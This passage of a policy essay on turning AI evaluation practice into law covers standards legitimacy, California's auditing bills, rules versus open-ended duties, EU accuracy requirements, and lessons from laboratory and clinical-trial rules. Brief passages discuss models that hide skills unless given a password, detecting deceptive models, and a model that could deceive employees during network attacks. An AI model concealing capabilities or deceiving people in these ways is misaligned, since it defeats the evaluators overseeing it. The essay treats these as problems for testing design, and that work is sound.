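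Nobody appears to have measured how much required AI tests displace exploratory work. But a minimum requirement doesn't forbid extra work. UK AISI used its automated tests to decide where to look harder, and a regulator could use a required test the same way, as long as a pass didn't end the investigation.

### Who writes the requirements

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that AI companies borrow authority from technical standards without earning it. Bodies such as ISO gain legitimacy partly from technical expertise and partly from procedures such as voting rules, balanced representation and ways of dealing with objections. In other industries, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. Abdu and Jacobs say AI companies often publish the evaluation first and then talk about it as though it were an agreed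 standard.

If written requirements let companies design their own evaluations, companies gain influence over questions that are not purely technical. To test whether a chatbot is safe for children, for example, a company has to decide which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. Having a test may then make the company look like an authority on child safety. Abdu and Jacobs think this moves power away from regulators, people with expertise in the harms, and the public. Companies can also choose whichever evaluations suit them, since there is little agreement on which ones are appropriate.

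Astra's launch illustrates the concern. OpenAI called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and four of the six alignment results in its table came from benchmarks labelled internal. These benchmarks may be good, but outsiders can't easily tell, and OpenAI both chose them and sells the model.

Abdu and Jacobs base their argument on the history of standards and what companies and officials say. They don't show that company-written tests detect fewer dangers than other tests. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, and without written requirements they already choose their own tests. The essay is therefore a stronger objection to turning company practice into law than to codification in general. Abdu and Jacobs themselves want policymakers to agree on meaningful standards before evaluations, with procedures that represent the public. They say this wouldn't fully solve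 the problem, because established standards bodies have also served private interests. Powerful firms have sometimes supported complex standards to keep competitors out.

### The dispute over California's auditors

California's two auditing bills drew several of these objections. The version of SB 813 before the Assembly in July 2026 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted in the Assembly's analysis, objected that seven people could not know enough about fields as different as healthcare, finance and cybersecurity, and noted that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. It also said the bill left unclear whether the commission's standards would be advice, unofficial benchmarks for regulators or conditions for complying with other laws.

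The Chamber also opposed AB 1405, along with three other business groups. The four groups called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive audit procedures, robust rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits.

The Assembly committee's staff instead saw the same facts as a reason to build a framework for audits. They thought the main obstacle to independent oversight was the lack of rules on who may conduct audits, what standards auditors must apply and how to keep them independent and competent. This is a good reply where the missing rules concern conflicts of interest, confidentiality or qualifications, because legislators can borrow those from accounting and other professions. The reply is weaker where the science is missing, since a commission can't write a sound procedure for detecting a deceptive model if nobody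 yet knows how to detect one reliably.

In August the legislature removed the commission and the plan for state-written standards. This dealt with the complaint about seven people, but it also removed seats reserved for an academic, a civil society representative and a workers' representative. The enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, requires the agency to include AI companies' engineers and safety experts in its working groups, but to consult consumer and labour groups only "as appropriate". It also omits a provision in the July version that would have allowed voluntary pilot programmes to test whether the standards worked.

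The legal uncertainty remained, because a court may consider an audit that followed a standard "identified" under the law, but the Business Software Alliance pointed out that the bill didn't specify who identifies a standard or by what criteria. It feared that companies would feel forced to buy audits as a defence against lawsuits. A company could also buy an undemanding audit for the same purpose, which wouldn't improve testing.

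### Rules on reporting and access

The arguments that evaluation is too immature to codify and that written requirements become outdated largely don't apply to reporting rules. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) proposes minimum disclosures for models that receive substantial public computing support in India. Developers would state the benchmark version, the software used to run it, how the model was prompted and what tools it could access. These requirements would still make sense if developers switched to a better test. When FrontierMath changed in June 2026, readers would have known from such disclosures which scores came from the version with the errors.

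Developers can game reporting rules too. If they must publish their final score but not the number of variants they tried, they can try 20 and publish the best score. Requiring them to disclose every variant would make this harder, though a regulator would need access to internal records to check. Requiring them to publish a score on one named benchmark would have most of the problems of a required test, because the score would become a target.

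Access rules, such as a right to spend 20 business days with a model, also give evaluators time to explore without revealing to the developer which questions to prepare for. The number of days may become outdated if tests grow longer. Access rules could also still create false assurance, since a company could advertise that outsiders had a month with its model without mentioning that they never saw the version with its safeguards removed.

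## How specific should the requirements be?

The objections to written requirements apply most strongly to specific rules, which set out in advance exactly what a developer must do. Lawmakers can avoid some of these objections by writing an open-ended duty, such as the AI Act's call for protocols that reflect the state of the art. But people must then work out later what the duty means in each case, which creates other problems. The better choice depends on the part of the evaluation.

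### Three ways to write one requirement

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) illustrates the choice with an example about airline pilots. Suppose a regulator wants pilots to retire when the accidents they might cause would cost society more than replacing them. It could bar everyone over 60, bar anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish tables of the combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors that disqualify a pilot.

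Diver compares these versions on three qualities. A rule is transparent if its readers agree on what the words mean, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if its results match the regulator's aim. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some dangerous ones fly. The ban on unreasonable risk looks congruent, but two examiners could easily disagree about the same pilot. The tables may be transparent and congruent, but they take a lot of work to use.

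A regulator that wanted evaluators to put enough effort into elicitation would have similar options:

- Evaluators must allow the model 100 million tokens per attempt.
- Evaluators must make an adequate effort to draw out the model's abilities.
- Evaluators must follow a table that sets the budget, tools and number of attempts for each kind of task and attacker.

Anyone with the logs can check compliance with the first version. But 100 million tokens is far more than a multiple-choice question needs and may be too little for a long cyberattack, since the model in UK AISI's simulation was still improving at that budget. The second version covers both cases but leaves the developer and the regulator to argue about what counts as "adequate". The third could fit well until prices or models changed.

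Drafters often try to clarify a vague duty by listing factors to consider. Diver points out that this adds little clarity unless they also state how much each factor counts. The Code of Practice's list of elicitation techniques has some of this weakness, although the Code sets a minimum level of skill.

Diver also suggests measuring these qualities by experiment. Researchers would ask a rule's intended readers to apply it to hypothetical cases. Agreement among the readers would measure transparency, agreement with the rule-maker's own answers would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. Diver considers such measures expensive and imperfect, but a small version seems affordable for AI evaluations. A regulator could show 20 test plans to a few developers, independent evaluators and members of its own staff, and ask which plans comply. If the readers agreed with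 one another but not with the drafters, the wording would be clear but would not match what the drafters intended.

### When a specific rule is worth its cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between rules and open-ended duties, which it calls standards, as mainly one of timing. A regulator that writes a specific rule works out its content once, before anyone acts. Under an open-ended duty, each developer has to work out what the duty requires, and a regulator or court may have to do so again afterwards. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question, since a rule written in advance can be simple or complicated.

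Whether a specific rule or an open-ended duty costs less can depend on how often people apply it. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs 100 to draft and 1 per use, while a duty costs 10 to draft and 10 per use. After five uses, the rule has cost 105 in total and the duty 60. The totals are equal at ten uses, and after 50 the rule has cost 150 and the duty 510.

If the field changes and the regulator has to redraft the text, the count starts again, so the rule needs more than ten uses between revisions. If the duty's wording can stay the same and only the rule has to be redrafted, the rule needs slightly more than eleven.

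Frontier AI has few developers and changes fast, which makes specific rules harder to justify. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that the Code of Practice's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time. If ten providers each release two models a year, a rule on how to test a new model for biological risk would be used 20 times a year and must last more than six months to be worthwhile. If five providers each release one model a year, it must last more than two years.

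Some rules apply far more often. A rule requiring evaluators to keep complete logs applies to every test run, and Anthropic alone had 141,006 runs to search after its 2026 incidents. With that many uses, the rule in the example would cost less than the duty even if it cost a million to draft. The reasons for keeping logs also don't change when a new model comes out.

Several other practices are common and stable enough for specific rules. Rules can require evaluators to record the model version and the number of attempts, exclude questions used for tuning from the final score, and check that a supposedly sealed test environment is sealed. Regulators can also forbid evaluators to own shares in the company whose model they test. The choice of benchmark, the best elicitation techniques and the score that indicates danger change too quickly for specific rules. A rule can still set a minimum testing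 period. It may need lengthening, but a regulator can change one number fairly easily.

The example leaves out the cost of wrong decisions, which could easily exceed the cost of drafting. Suppose an outdated rule misses a danger in one use out of 20 that a case-by-case judgement would have caught, and each miss costs 1,000. That adds an average of 50 to every use, so the rule never becomes cheaper. Developers interpreting a vague duty could also miss dangers that a clear rule would have caught. Diver describes this as a trade-off between errors of misspecification, where the rule-maker writes the wrong thing, and errors of misapplication, where people misread a vague text. Nobody seems to have measured either kind for AI evaluations.

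Diver's analysis also suggests which requirements should be vaguer. Licensing criteria tend to be less precise than prohibitions because officials use them to predict how something complex will turn out. Deciding whether to release a frontier model involves a similar prediction. Clear rules matter more for conduct that people can easily hide, such as discarding the test runs that went badly.

Diver argues that large groups find it easier to agree on loose wording. More than 1,000 participants contributed to the Code of Practice, so its open-ended passages may reflect the difficulty of reaching agreement as well as the state of the science. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, has generally favoured precision, but Diver, who prepared a report for it, concluded that the best degree of precision varies from rule to rule.

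### Performance requirements and duties to plan

Lawmakers can do more than prescribe a method or name a broad goal. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work they affect. Some rules prescribe the equipment or steps a company must use. Performance requirements set a result and let the company decide how to achieve it. Management rules require the company to plan by identifying its risks, writing procedures to control them and usually keeping records.

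Prescribed methods work best when companies are alike and their technology is stable, and performance requirements work best when regulators can measure the result cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for requiring companies to make their own plans is strongest where neither condition holds, as in food safety. Inspectors can't see or smell most microbes, laboratory results may arrive after the meat has been shipped, and processors work in different ways. US regulators therefore require food companies to list the hazards at each stage, choose the points where they can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it and plan what to do if something goes wrong.

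Frontier AI also fits this description. A regulator can't directly measure the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe, and both the models and the ways of testing them change within months. California and Illinois impose planning duties of this kind by requiring developers to write frameworks. Both states also require developers to follow their frameworks, whereas a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required companies to make plans but not to carry them out.

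The weakness of a planning duty is that a company can write a plan that mainly keeps its own costs down. Someone has to judge whether the planning was rigorous, and Coglianese and Lazer were troubled by early data from the food programme on whether regulators had the capacity to do this. They also say that inspectors can't enforce the criteria for a plan consistently if they are too loose, but that companies lose the freedom that justified the planning duty if the criteria are too detailed.

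A performance requirement could work for statistical precision, which a regulator can calculate. Suppose the law required the 95% margin of error on a score to be no more than 5 points either way. By the formula in the first section, a model that answers half the questions correctly would need about 385 independent questions, while one that answers 10% correctly would need about 140. A fixed rule of 385 questions would require more than necessary in the second case, and too few if the questions came in related groups. The performance requirement covers all these cases without being redrafted, though meeting it wouldn't show whether the questions measure the right thing.

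### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start mainly with high-level principles for frontier AI and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves, though some requirements could be specific from the start. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers applied the principles, and governments would urgently build up their regulators' expertise. Legislation would be the broadest, regulations more specific and technical standards the most specific.

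They base this advice on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
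- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues say that a more rule-heavy approach may be better if these assumptions are wrong. The second assumption has become less true of automated benchmarks since 2024, because NIST and the International Network have written detailed guidance on them. It still seems true of red-teaming and propensity tests. Lawmakers could therefore start writing specific rules for benchmarks while leaving duties for the other tests open-ended.

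The fourth and fifth assumptions also create a problem for the advice itself, because a developer with the wrong incentives may interpret a principle to suit itself, and a regulator without expertise may not notice. Schuett and colleagues' answer is close oversight, but the European Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff. When oversight is this limited, it makes sense to write specific rules early for whatever a small team can check, such as logs, access and testing time.

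Regulation can become less specific as a field matures. Schuett and colleagues describe how US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants. These were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island, so from the 1990s the regulators moved towards principles. However, they had started with more expertise than the industry because the military developed the technology first, whereas AI regulators are starting with less expertise than the industry.

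### What happens when a duty is too vague

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from its duties for frontier models, show the problems with open-ended duties. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that helps diagnose disease, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to be robust, which roughly means they keep working well when conditions change.

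*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Suppose that 200 people in a population of 100,000 have melanoma. An app that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99.8% of the time and finds no cancer. Another app finds 180 of the 200 cancers but wrongly alarms 5% of the healthy people, or 4,990. It is the only one of the two worth using, even though its accuracy is lower, at 95%.

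A provider has to make four choices before it can say its system is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to weigh them against each other, which data to test on and what score is acceptable. Each choice involves a judgement about which mistakes matter most. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think technical standards are unlikely to settle these questions, because standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements and the uses of AI vary so much. They expect the standards to focus on procedure and leave the key decisions to providers.

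The meaning of robustness also depends on context. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of similar image-recognition models. In one, researchers tested a model that looks for kidney cancer in tissue images against six kinds of deliberate attack on the images. In the other, they trained a model to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. A law that required only one of these tests would leave untested either a model's resistance to tampering or its performance on patients from another country.

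The EU planned to fill in the details with harmonised standards, which are technical standards that providers can follow to be legally presumed compliant. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the job in May 2023. The deadline was 30 April 2025, but by late 2025 they expected to finish in early 2026, according to Tamponi and colleagues. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reported that no adopted standard, guideline or court decision yet clarified what level of accuracy was appropriate. A standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was in progress.

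For general-purpose models, the EU avoided this delay by having independent experts lead the drafting of the Code of Practice, which took eleven months. Soder and Prović say the traditional route through standards bodies can take years. But the Code was faster partly because it leaves open many questions that a full technical standard would need to answer.

Vague requirements have done less damage than the delay to the harmonised standard might suggest. Providers can still test their systems without the standard, and a vague duty lets a careful provider choose the right test for tissue images or X-rays. The main risk is that a less careful provider will choose the metric that makes its product look best, and the authorities will have no agreed basis for objecting.

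### What happens when a rule outlives the science

The rules for hiring tests are an example of the opposite failure. In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which describe when employers need evidence that a hiring test is valid and what kinds of evidence are acceptable. The Guidelines are not a statute, but courts have often relied on them.

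Under the Guidelines' best-known rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence that the test disadvantages the lower-scoring group. An employer that hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.6 and fails the rule, although such a small difference could easily be chance. An employer that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.82 and passes, although the gap is very unlikely to be chance. The Guidelines allow exceptions for both situations, so applying them still requires some of the judgement that a purely numerical rule would avoid.

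The Guidelines' treatment of validity became more outdated. They recognise three kinds of study, which check whether high scorers do better at work, whether the test resembles the job, and whether it measures a trait the job requires. These categories matched the testing standards that American psychologists and educational researchers had published in 1974. Their professional associations revised those standards in 1985, 1999 and 2014, and since 1999 the standards have treated validity as a single question that many kinds of evidence can help answer. The agencies, however, kept the three categories for more than four decades.

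As a safeguard against this, the Guidelines committed the agencies to considering new ways of showing validity once psychologists accepted them. But nobody had to rewrite the text by a certain date. The questions behind the old categories are still sensible, so it is hard to say how much harm the categories did. A requirement to give evidence that the test predicts job performance, without fixed categories, would probably have aged better.

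AI laws contain specific numbers too. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Soder and Prović, that threshold covered about 33 models when the Code came out in July 2025. They thought this was too many for a chapter of the Code aimed at the most advanced models.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, worried about the opposite error, that a threshold based on training compute might miss a dangerous model. Developers can also improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers, and the threshold doesn't count that compute. Caputo expected this to matter soon because gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, seemed to be running out. Those gains have since sped up, so that reason is out of date, but training compute is still only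 an indirect measure of what a model can do.

The AI Act limits the damage from a badly chosen threshold. Crossing it creates only a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or update the threshold. A similar combination could work for evaluations, with a specific rule to settle ordinary cases quickly and an open-ended duty to cover unforeseen ones.

### Ways to keep a requirement current

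Regular review is the simplest remedy, and California's SB 813 provides for it every year. But frontier AI can change a lot in a year. FrontierMath's hardest problem set went from almost unsolved to almost completely solved in fourteen months, during which an annual review would have happened once. Regulators could also require a review after certain events, such as a model first scoring above 80% on a required test or someone finding serious errors in the questions.

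Another remedy is to write requirements in two tiers. The US Food and Drug Administration has binding general rules for food companies' safety plans and more detailed, non-binding guidance. According to Coglianese and Lazer, a company may depart from the guidance if it can show scientifically that its method is as safe. An AI regulator could likewise require strong elicitation in a binding rule and describe current techniques in guidance that it updates often. Companies may still treat the guidance as binding because following it seems safest, so the regulator would need to accept good alternatives in practice.

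A law can also refer to a document that someone else maintains. If it names a particular edition, everyone knows what the law requires, but that edition will become outdated. Referring to the latest edition keeps the law current but gives whoever writes the document power over what the law means. Tamponi and colleagues point out that copyright restricts access to technical standards, so the public may be unable to read the text that companies must follow. A reference also achieves nothing until the document exists, as the EU's wait for harmonised standards shows.

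Tamponi and colleagues propose combining general standards with more specific ones for each field, supported by a public collection of recommended tests. Companies could suggest new methods and describe their experience with old ones, and the standards bodies would use this input to decide what to update. This could speed up updates, but companies might recommend tests that suit their own products. The suggestions would not be binding until the standards bodies acted on them, which gives some protection.

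A safe harbour protects a company that follows an approved method but lets others use a different one. The presumption of compliance that comes with harmonised standards works this way. Safe harbours suit companies that want certainty, and they don't stop better evaluators from trying something new. But a developer may keep using an approved test after learning that it misses something. Lawmakers could prevent this by ending the protection once the developer has good evidence that the test fails, such as a contradictory red-teaming result.

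Expiry dates force lawmakers to look at a rule again. But if they are busy or can't agree, the rule disappears even if it is still useful. It would be safer to attach the expiry date only to the specific rule and keep a permanent, open-ended duty alongside it. If a required biology benchmark expired, for instance, developers would still have to test for biological risk and defend their choice of method. The rule should also last long enough to justify the work of drafting it.

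### Declaring and justifying assumptions

These remedies keep a text up to date, but they don't ensure that a test supports the conclusion a developer draws from it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers list the assumptions behind their evaluations and explain why each one holds. Outside experts would review the list, and developers would publish it unless that would help attackers.

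For an existing model, they identify three main assumptions: that the evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task those tests represent, and that the evaluators have elicited the model's capabilities.

Suppose a developer says its new model can't take over a small company's computer network without expert help. In testing, the model failed on all 40 practice networks. A model with a 7% chance of success on each network would still fail on all 40 about 5% of the time, so the result alone doesn't rule out an occasional success.

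In its declaration, the developer first says it has considered attacks through unpatched software, stolen passwords and badly configured machines. It supports this list with records of recent break-ins and interviews with professional security testers. A reviewer who reads the same records notices that many attackers start by deceiving an employee, a method missing from the developer's list.

The developer next says that the practice networks are easier to attack than real ones, because they contain known flaws and nobody defends them. A model that fails there should therefore fail against a real company. The reviewer accepts this for purely technical attacks. But the practice networks have no employees to deceive, so a model that is good at deception could find a real company easier to attack.

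On elicitation, the developer reports that it used a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and gave it the usual hacking tools. It also reports that when it raised the budget from 100 million to 200 million tokens, the model got no further into the networks. The reviewer checks the logs and accepts this. If the model had still been making progress at the higher budget, the developer would have had to test with an even larger budget or make a weaker claim.

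The review therefore reveals a problem that readers could easily miss if they saw only the headline result of no successes in 40 attempts. The developer can add simulated employees and test again, or limit its claim to technical attacks and protect against deception another way.

Barnett and Thiergart list seven further assumptions that the developer needs if it also wants to use the result to show that its next model will be safe. Two of them are that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does, and that the developer tests often enough to notice them in time. They think nobody can currently justify the assumption that warning signs will appear well in advance, because no method can predict whether they will come first or by how much. In the example, the developer could make a claim about this model but would have to test the next one separately.

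The proposal would fill the gap that the Code of Practice leaves on construct validity. It should also stay useful when the tests change, because the questions remain the same. But developers could copy justifications from one report to the next, and the reviewers would need enough expertise and independence to object.

The most controversial part of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is that development of high-risk systems would stop if developers could not show that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". This is demanding because even if reviewers thought each of the three main assumptions was 90% likely to hold, the chance of all three holding would be only 73%, assuming they were independent. Barnett and Thiergart also say it is unclear how anyone could currently justify some of the assumptions for a model that might act dangerously on its own. Applied strictly, their proposal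 could halt much of frontier AI development, even though it looks like a documentation rule.

Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is high may welcome that result. Legislators who don't want it could adopt the declaration and review without the automatic halt. An unjustified assumption would then limit what the developer could claim, and the regulator would decide separately whether the remaining uncertainty was acceptable.

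## What did codified testing rules change in medicine and toxicology?

Regulators and researchers began writing rules for drug and chemical tests decades ago. Record-keeping rules addressed fraud but left laboratories free to run insensitive tests. Researchers reported far fewer successes from large heart trials once they had to declare their main outcome, although other changes may explain part of the fall. Requirements to publish results seem to have worked best where sponsors needed something from whoever checked compliance.

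### Honest records and insensitive tests

In the 1970s, US regulators relied on private laboratories to test whether chemicals harmed animals. Outside scientists rarely reviewed or repeated this work. One of the largest laboratories was Industrial Bio-Test, a subsidiary of the Nalco Chemical Company. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) describes how a federal inquiry into sloppy laboratory work grew into a criminal investigation of Industrial Bio-Test. The Environmental Protection Agency told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and the affair cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States. In 1983, three men from the laboratory received prison sentences for doctoring data.

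The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its rules on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in 1978. Laboratories must write a protocol before a study, calibrate their equipment, keep the raw data and admit inspectors. They must record planned changes to the protocol as amendments and unplanned ones as deviations. A quality assurance unit, separate from the staff running the study, checks that the laboratory follows these rules. Anyone who invents a result must therefore also forge a consistent set of dosing records, measurements and specimens. It is hard to say how much fraud the rules prevented, because nobody knows how many laboratories doctored data undetected before 1978.

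Myers and colleagues object that GLP governs a study's records, not its design. Their example is bisphenol A, a chemical that mimics the hormone oestrogen. US and European regulators had declared it safe at current exposure levels, mainly because of a few industry-funded GLP studies. The regulators gave much less weight to hundreds of academic studies, many of which reported harm at low doses.

Two of the GLP studies included a positive control, a substance already known to have an effect. If the control shows no effect, the experiment can't detect the kind of effect being tested for. The researchers used a powerful synthetic oestrogen as the control and found that it had no effect on any outcome, so a US government panel rejected both studies as unusable. In another GLP study, researchers used a strain of rat that responds to contraceptive oestrogen only at doses of at least 50 micrograms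 per kilogram of body weight a day, while women on the pill take about 0.3. In a third case, the untreated mice had prostates over 70% heavier than other laboratories had found in similar mice. Myers and colleagues suspected that the staff had weighed surrounding tissue too, an error that even perfect records would not have corrected.

The toxicologist Rochelle Tyl, who ran the mouse study, defended GLP in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009). She argued that GLP assures sensitivity and validity by requiring laboratories to verify the study design and use appropriate statistics. In *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* (2010), vom Saal and Myers replied that her treatment of the prostate weights was evidence that GLP can be unreliable. In *Good Laboratory Practices* (2009), an earlier reply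 to other correspondents, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues had said they did not object to the rules' original purpose of reducing fraud through better records. Both sides were defending their own research. Whoever was right about bisphenol A, the failed positive controls are hard to reconcile with Tyl's claim that GLP assures sensitivity.

An AI developer could likewise keep complete logs of a test that gives the model too few attempts or poor tools. Logs are worth requiring because they would let an outsider notice these flaws, but someone has to read them. Regulators could also repeat the bisphenol A mistake by treating compliance with a record-keeping rule as a sign of a good test, and then discounting a university team's finding of a dangerous ability because it lacked the approved paperwork.

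The positive control would be worth borrowing for AI evaluations. Researchers could train a model to have a particular hacking skill but hide it unless the prompt contains a password, then ask an evaluation team to test that model without the password. If the team fails to find the skill, its low score for a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. A rule requiring this check wouldn't name a benchmark, so it should go out of date more slowly than most rules about method. The check would still be imperfect, because a deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to find than one a model happens not to show.

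### Declaring the outcome in advance

In clinical trials, researchers with honest records can still choose which result to emphasise. A heart trial may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and other outcomes. Suppose a drug does nothing and the researchers examine ten unrelated outcomes. At the usual 5% significance level, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Researchers who can pick their main outcome afterwards can publish that one as a success. Requiring them to name it beforehand reduces the chance of a false success to 2.5%. Real outcomes are related, so the difference is usually smaller.

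A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare their primary outcome, and many leading journals later refused to publish unregistered trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

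The paper's best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to make that measure the main outcome, about half of the later trials could have looked like successes, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin also checked some rival explanations. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), which is evidence against a shift towards comparing new drugs with effective older ones. They thought a shortage of promising new drugs was an unlikely cause, since nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied. They could not rule out that better routine care had left less room for improvement, or that the Institute's closer involvement in later trials had changed the results.

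A change in what the trials measured can't explain most of the drop in the success rate. In their tables, roughly 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured something indirect, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the later 25. That shift alone could have reduced the success rate, because it is easier to lower someone's blood pressure than to prevent a death. But among the trials that measured deaths or illness, about 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

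Two other details weaken the case that registration caused the fall. Seven of the earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome. Even if all seven reported a benefit that the researchers had picked afterwards, at least 10 of the other 23 (43%) still showed one. Registration can explain the rest of the fall only if researchers had also been changing outcomes that they presented as planned. In addition, 12 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before the 1997 law. Their researchers registered them before publishing but can't have done so before the trials began. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study doesn't show cause. Registration probably accounts for part of the fall, but it would be a mistake to credit it with all 49 percentage points.

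The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required sponsors of many trials to register them and report the results. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compared trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the law. Of 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 never appeared in a journal and 7 appeared with a misleading interpretation. Of 6 such trials under the law, all appeared and 1 had a misleading interpretation. The improvement is large, but with only six later trials, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable about 8% of the time.

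### What a declaration would do for AI evaluations

The International Network already recommends that AI evaluators settle their plans before collecting data. The medical evidence supports this, but unlike a drug company, a developer testing for a dangerous ability usually hopes to find nothing.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each test setup independently has a 30% chance of missing it. A developer that tries five setups and publishes only the most reassuring result has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of being able to report that the model is safe. If it must choose one setup in advance, that chance falls to 30%. Requiring it to publish all five results helps far more, because the chance that all five miss the ability is only about 0.2% (0.3⁵).

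Unplanned findings also deserve more weight in AI evaluations than in medicine. A surprising benefit in one subgroup of patients may be a fluke, and checking it can take another trial lasting years. If an evaluator happens to find a way to make a model write a working cyberattack, a colleague can rerun the attack the same day. A rule that discounted findings outside the declared plan would discourage the exploratory work that finds the most worrying abilities.

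Declaring the plan in advance is more useful for thresholds. A developer that sees a score of 48% can easily persuade itself that danger begins at 50%, but not if it has already written down 40%. It could still declare a weak test with a generous threshold and follow that plan exactly, just as a registered heart trial can still be too small.

### Reporting duties without fines

The 2007 law generally gives sponsors one year after collecting the last data on the primary outcome to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov. People disagreed for a decade about which trials it covered. A detailed regulation took effect in 2017 and confirmed fines of more than $10,000 a day.

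DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 2,686 of these trials (63.8%), including 1,722 (40.9% of all those due) on time. The share reported on time had not risen since July 2018. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but they found no record that it had taken any enforcement action under the regulation.

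The law still had some effect. Reporting rose steeply as the one-year deadline approached, which would be unlikely if sponsors were ignoring it. But many sponsors apparently judged that missing the deadline would have no consequences.

More results are public now. In 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry, and TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* reports 21.5% from an independent tracker. The 2019 figure was 36.2%, though the three counts use different methods. TranspariMED, which campaigns for open trial data, says the law is hard to enforce because officials have to search each trial's files to find out whether it applies.

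Enforcement has remained light. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026) counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal ones since 2021. The FDA cited its discretion in refusing a petition to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. TranspariMED knows of no fines. In March 2026 the agency instead sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026). TranspariMED's founder expects the reminders to prompt the reporting of hundreds of missing results, because similar reminders worked in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind the petition, worried that they would be "more symbolic than substantive".

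The reporting rules set no requirements for how sponsors design or run a trial, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*, so even full compliance would not change the trials themselves. The rules do give readers a second account, in the registry, to compare with the published one. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared the two accounts for late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials.

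### A checklist that journals endorse

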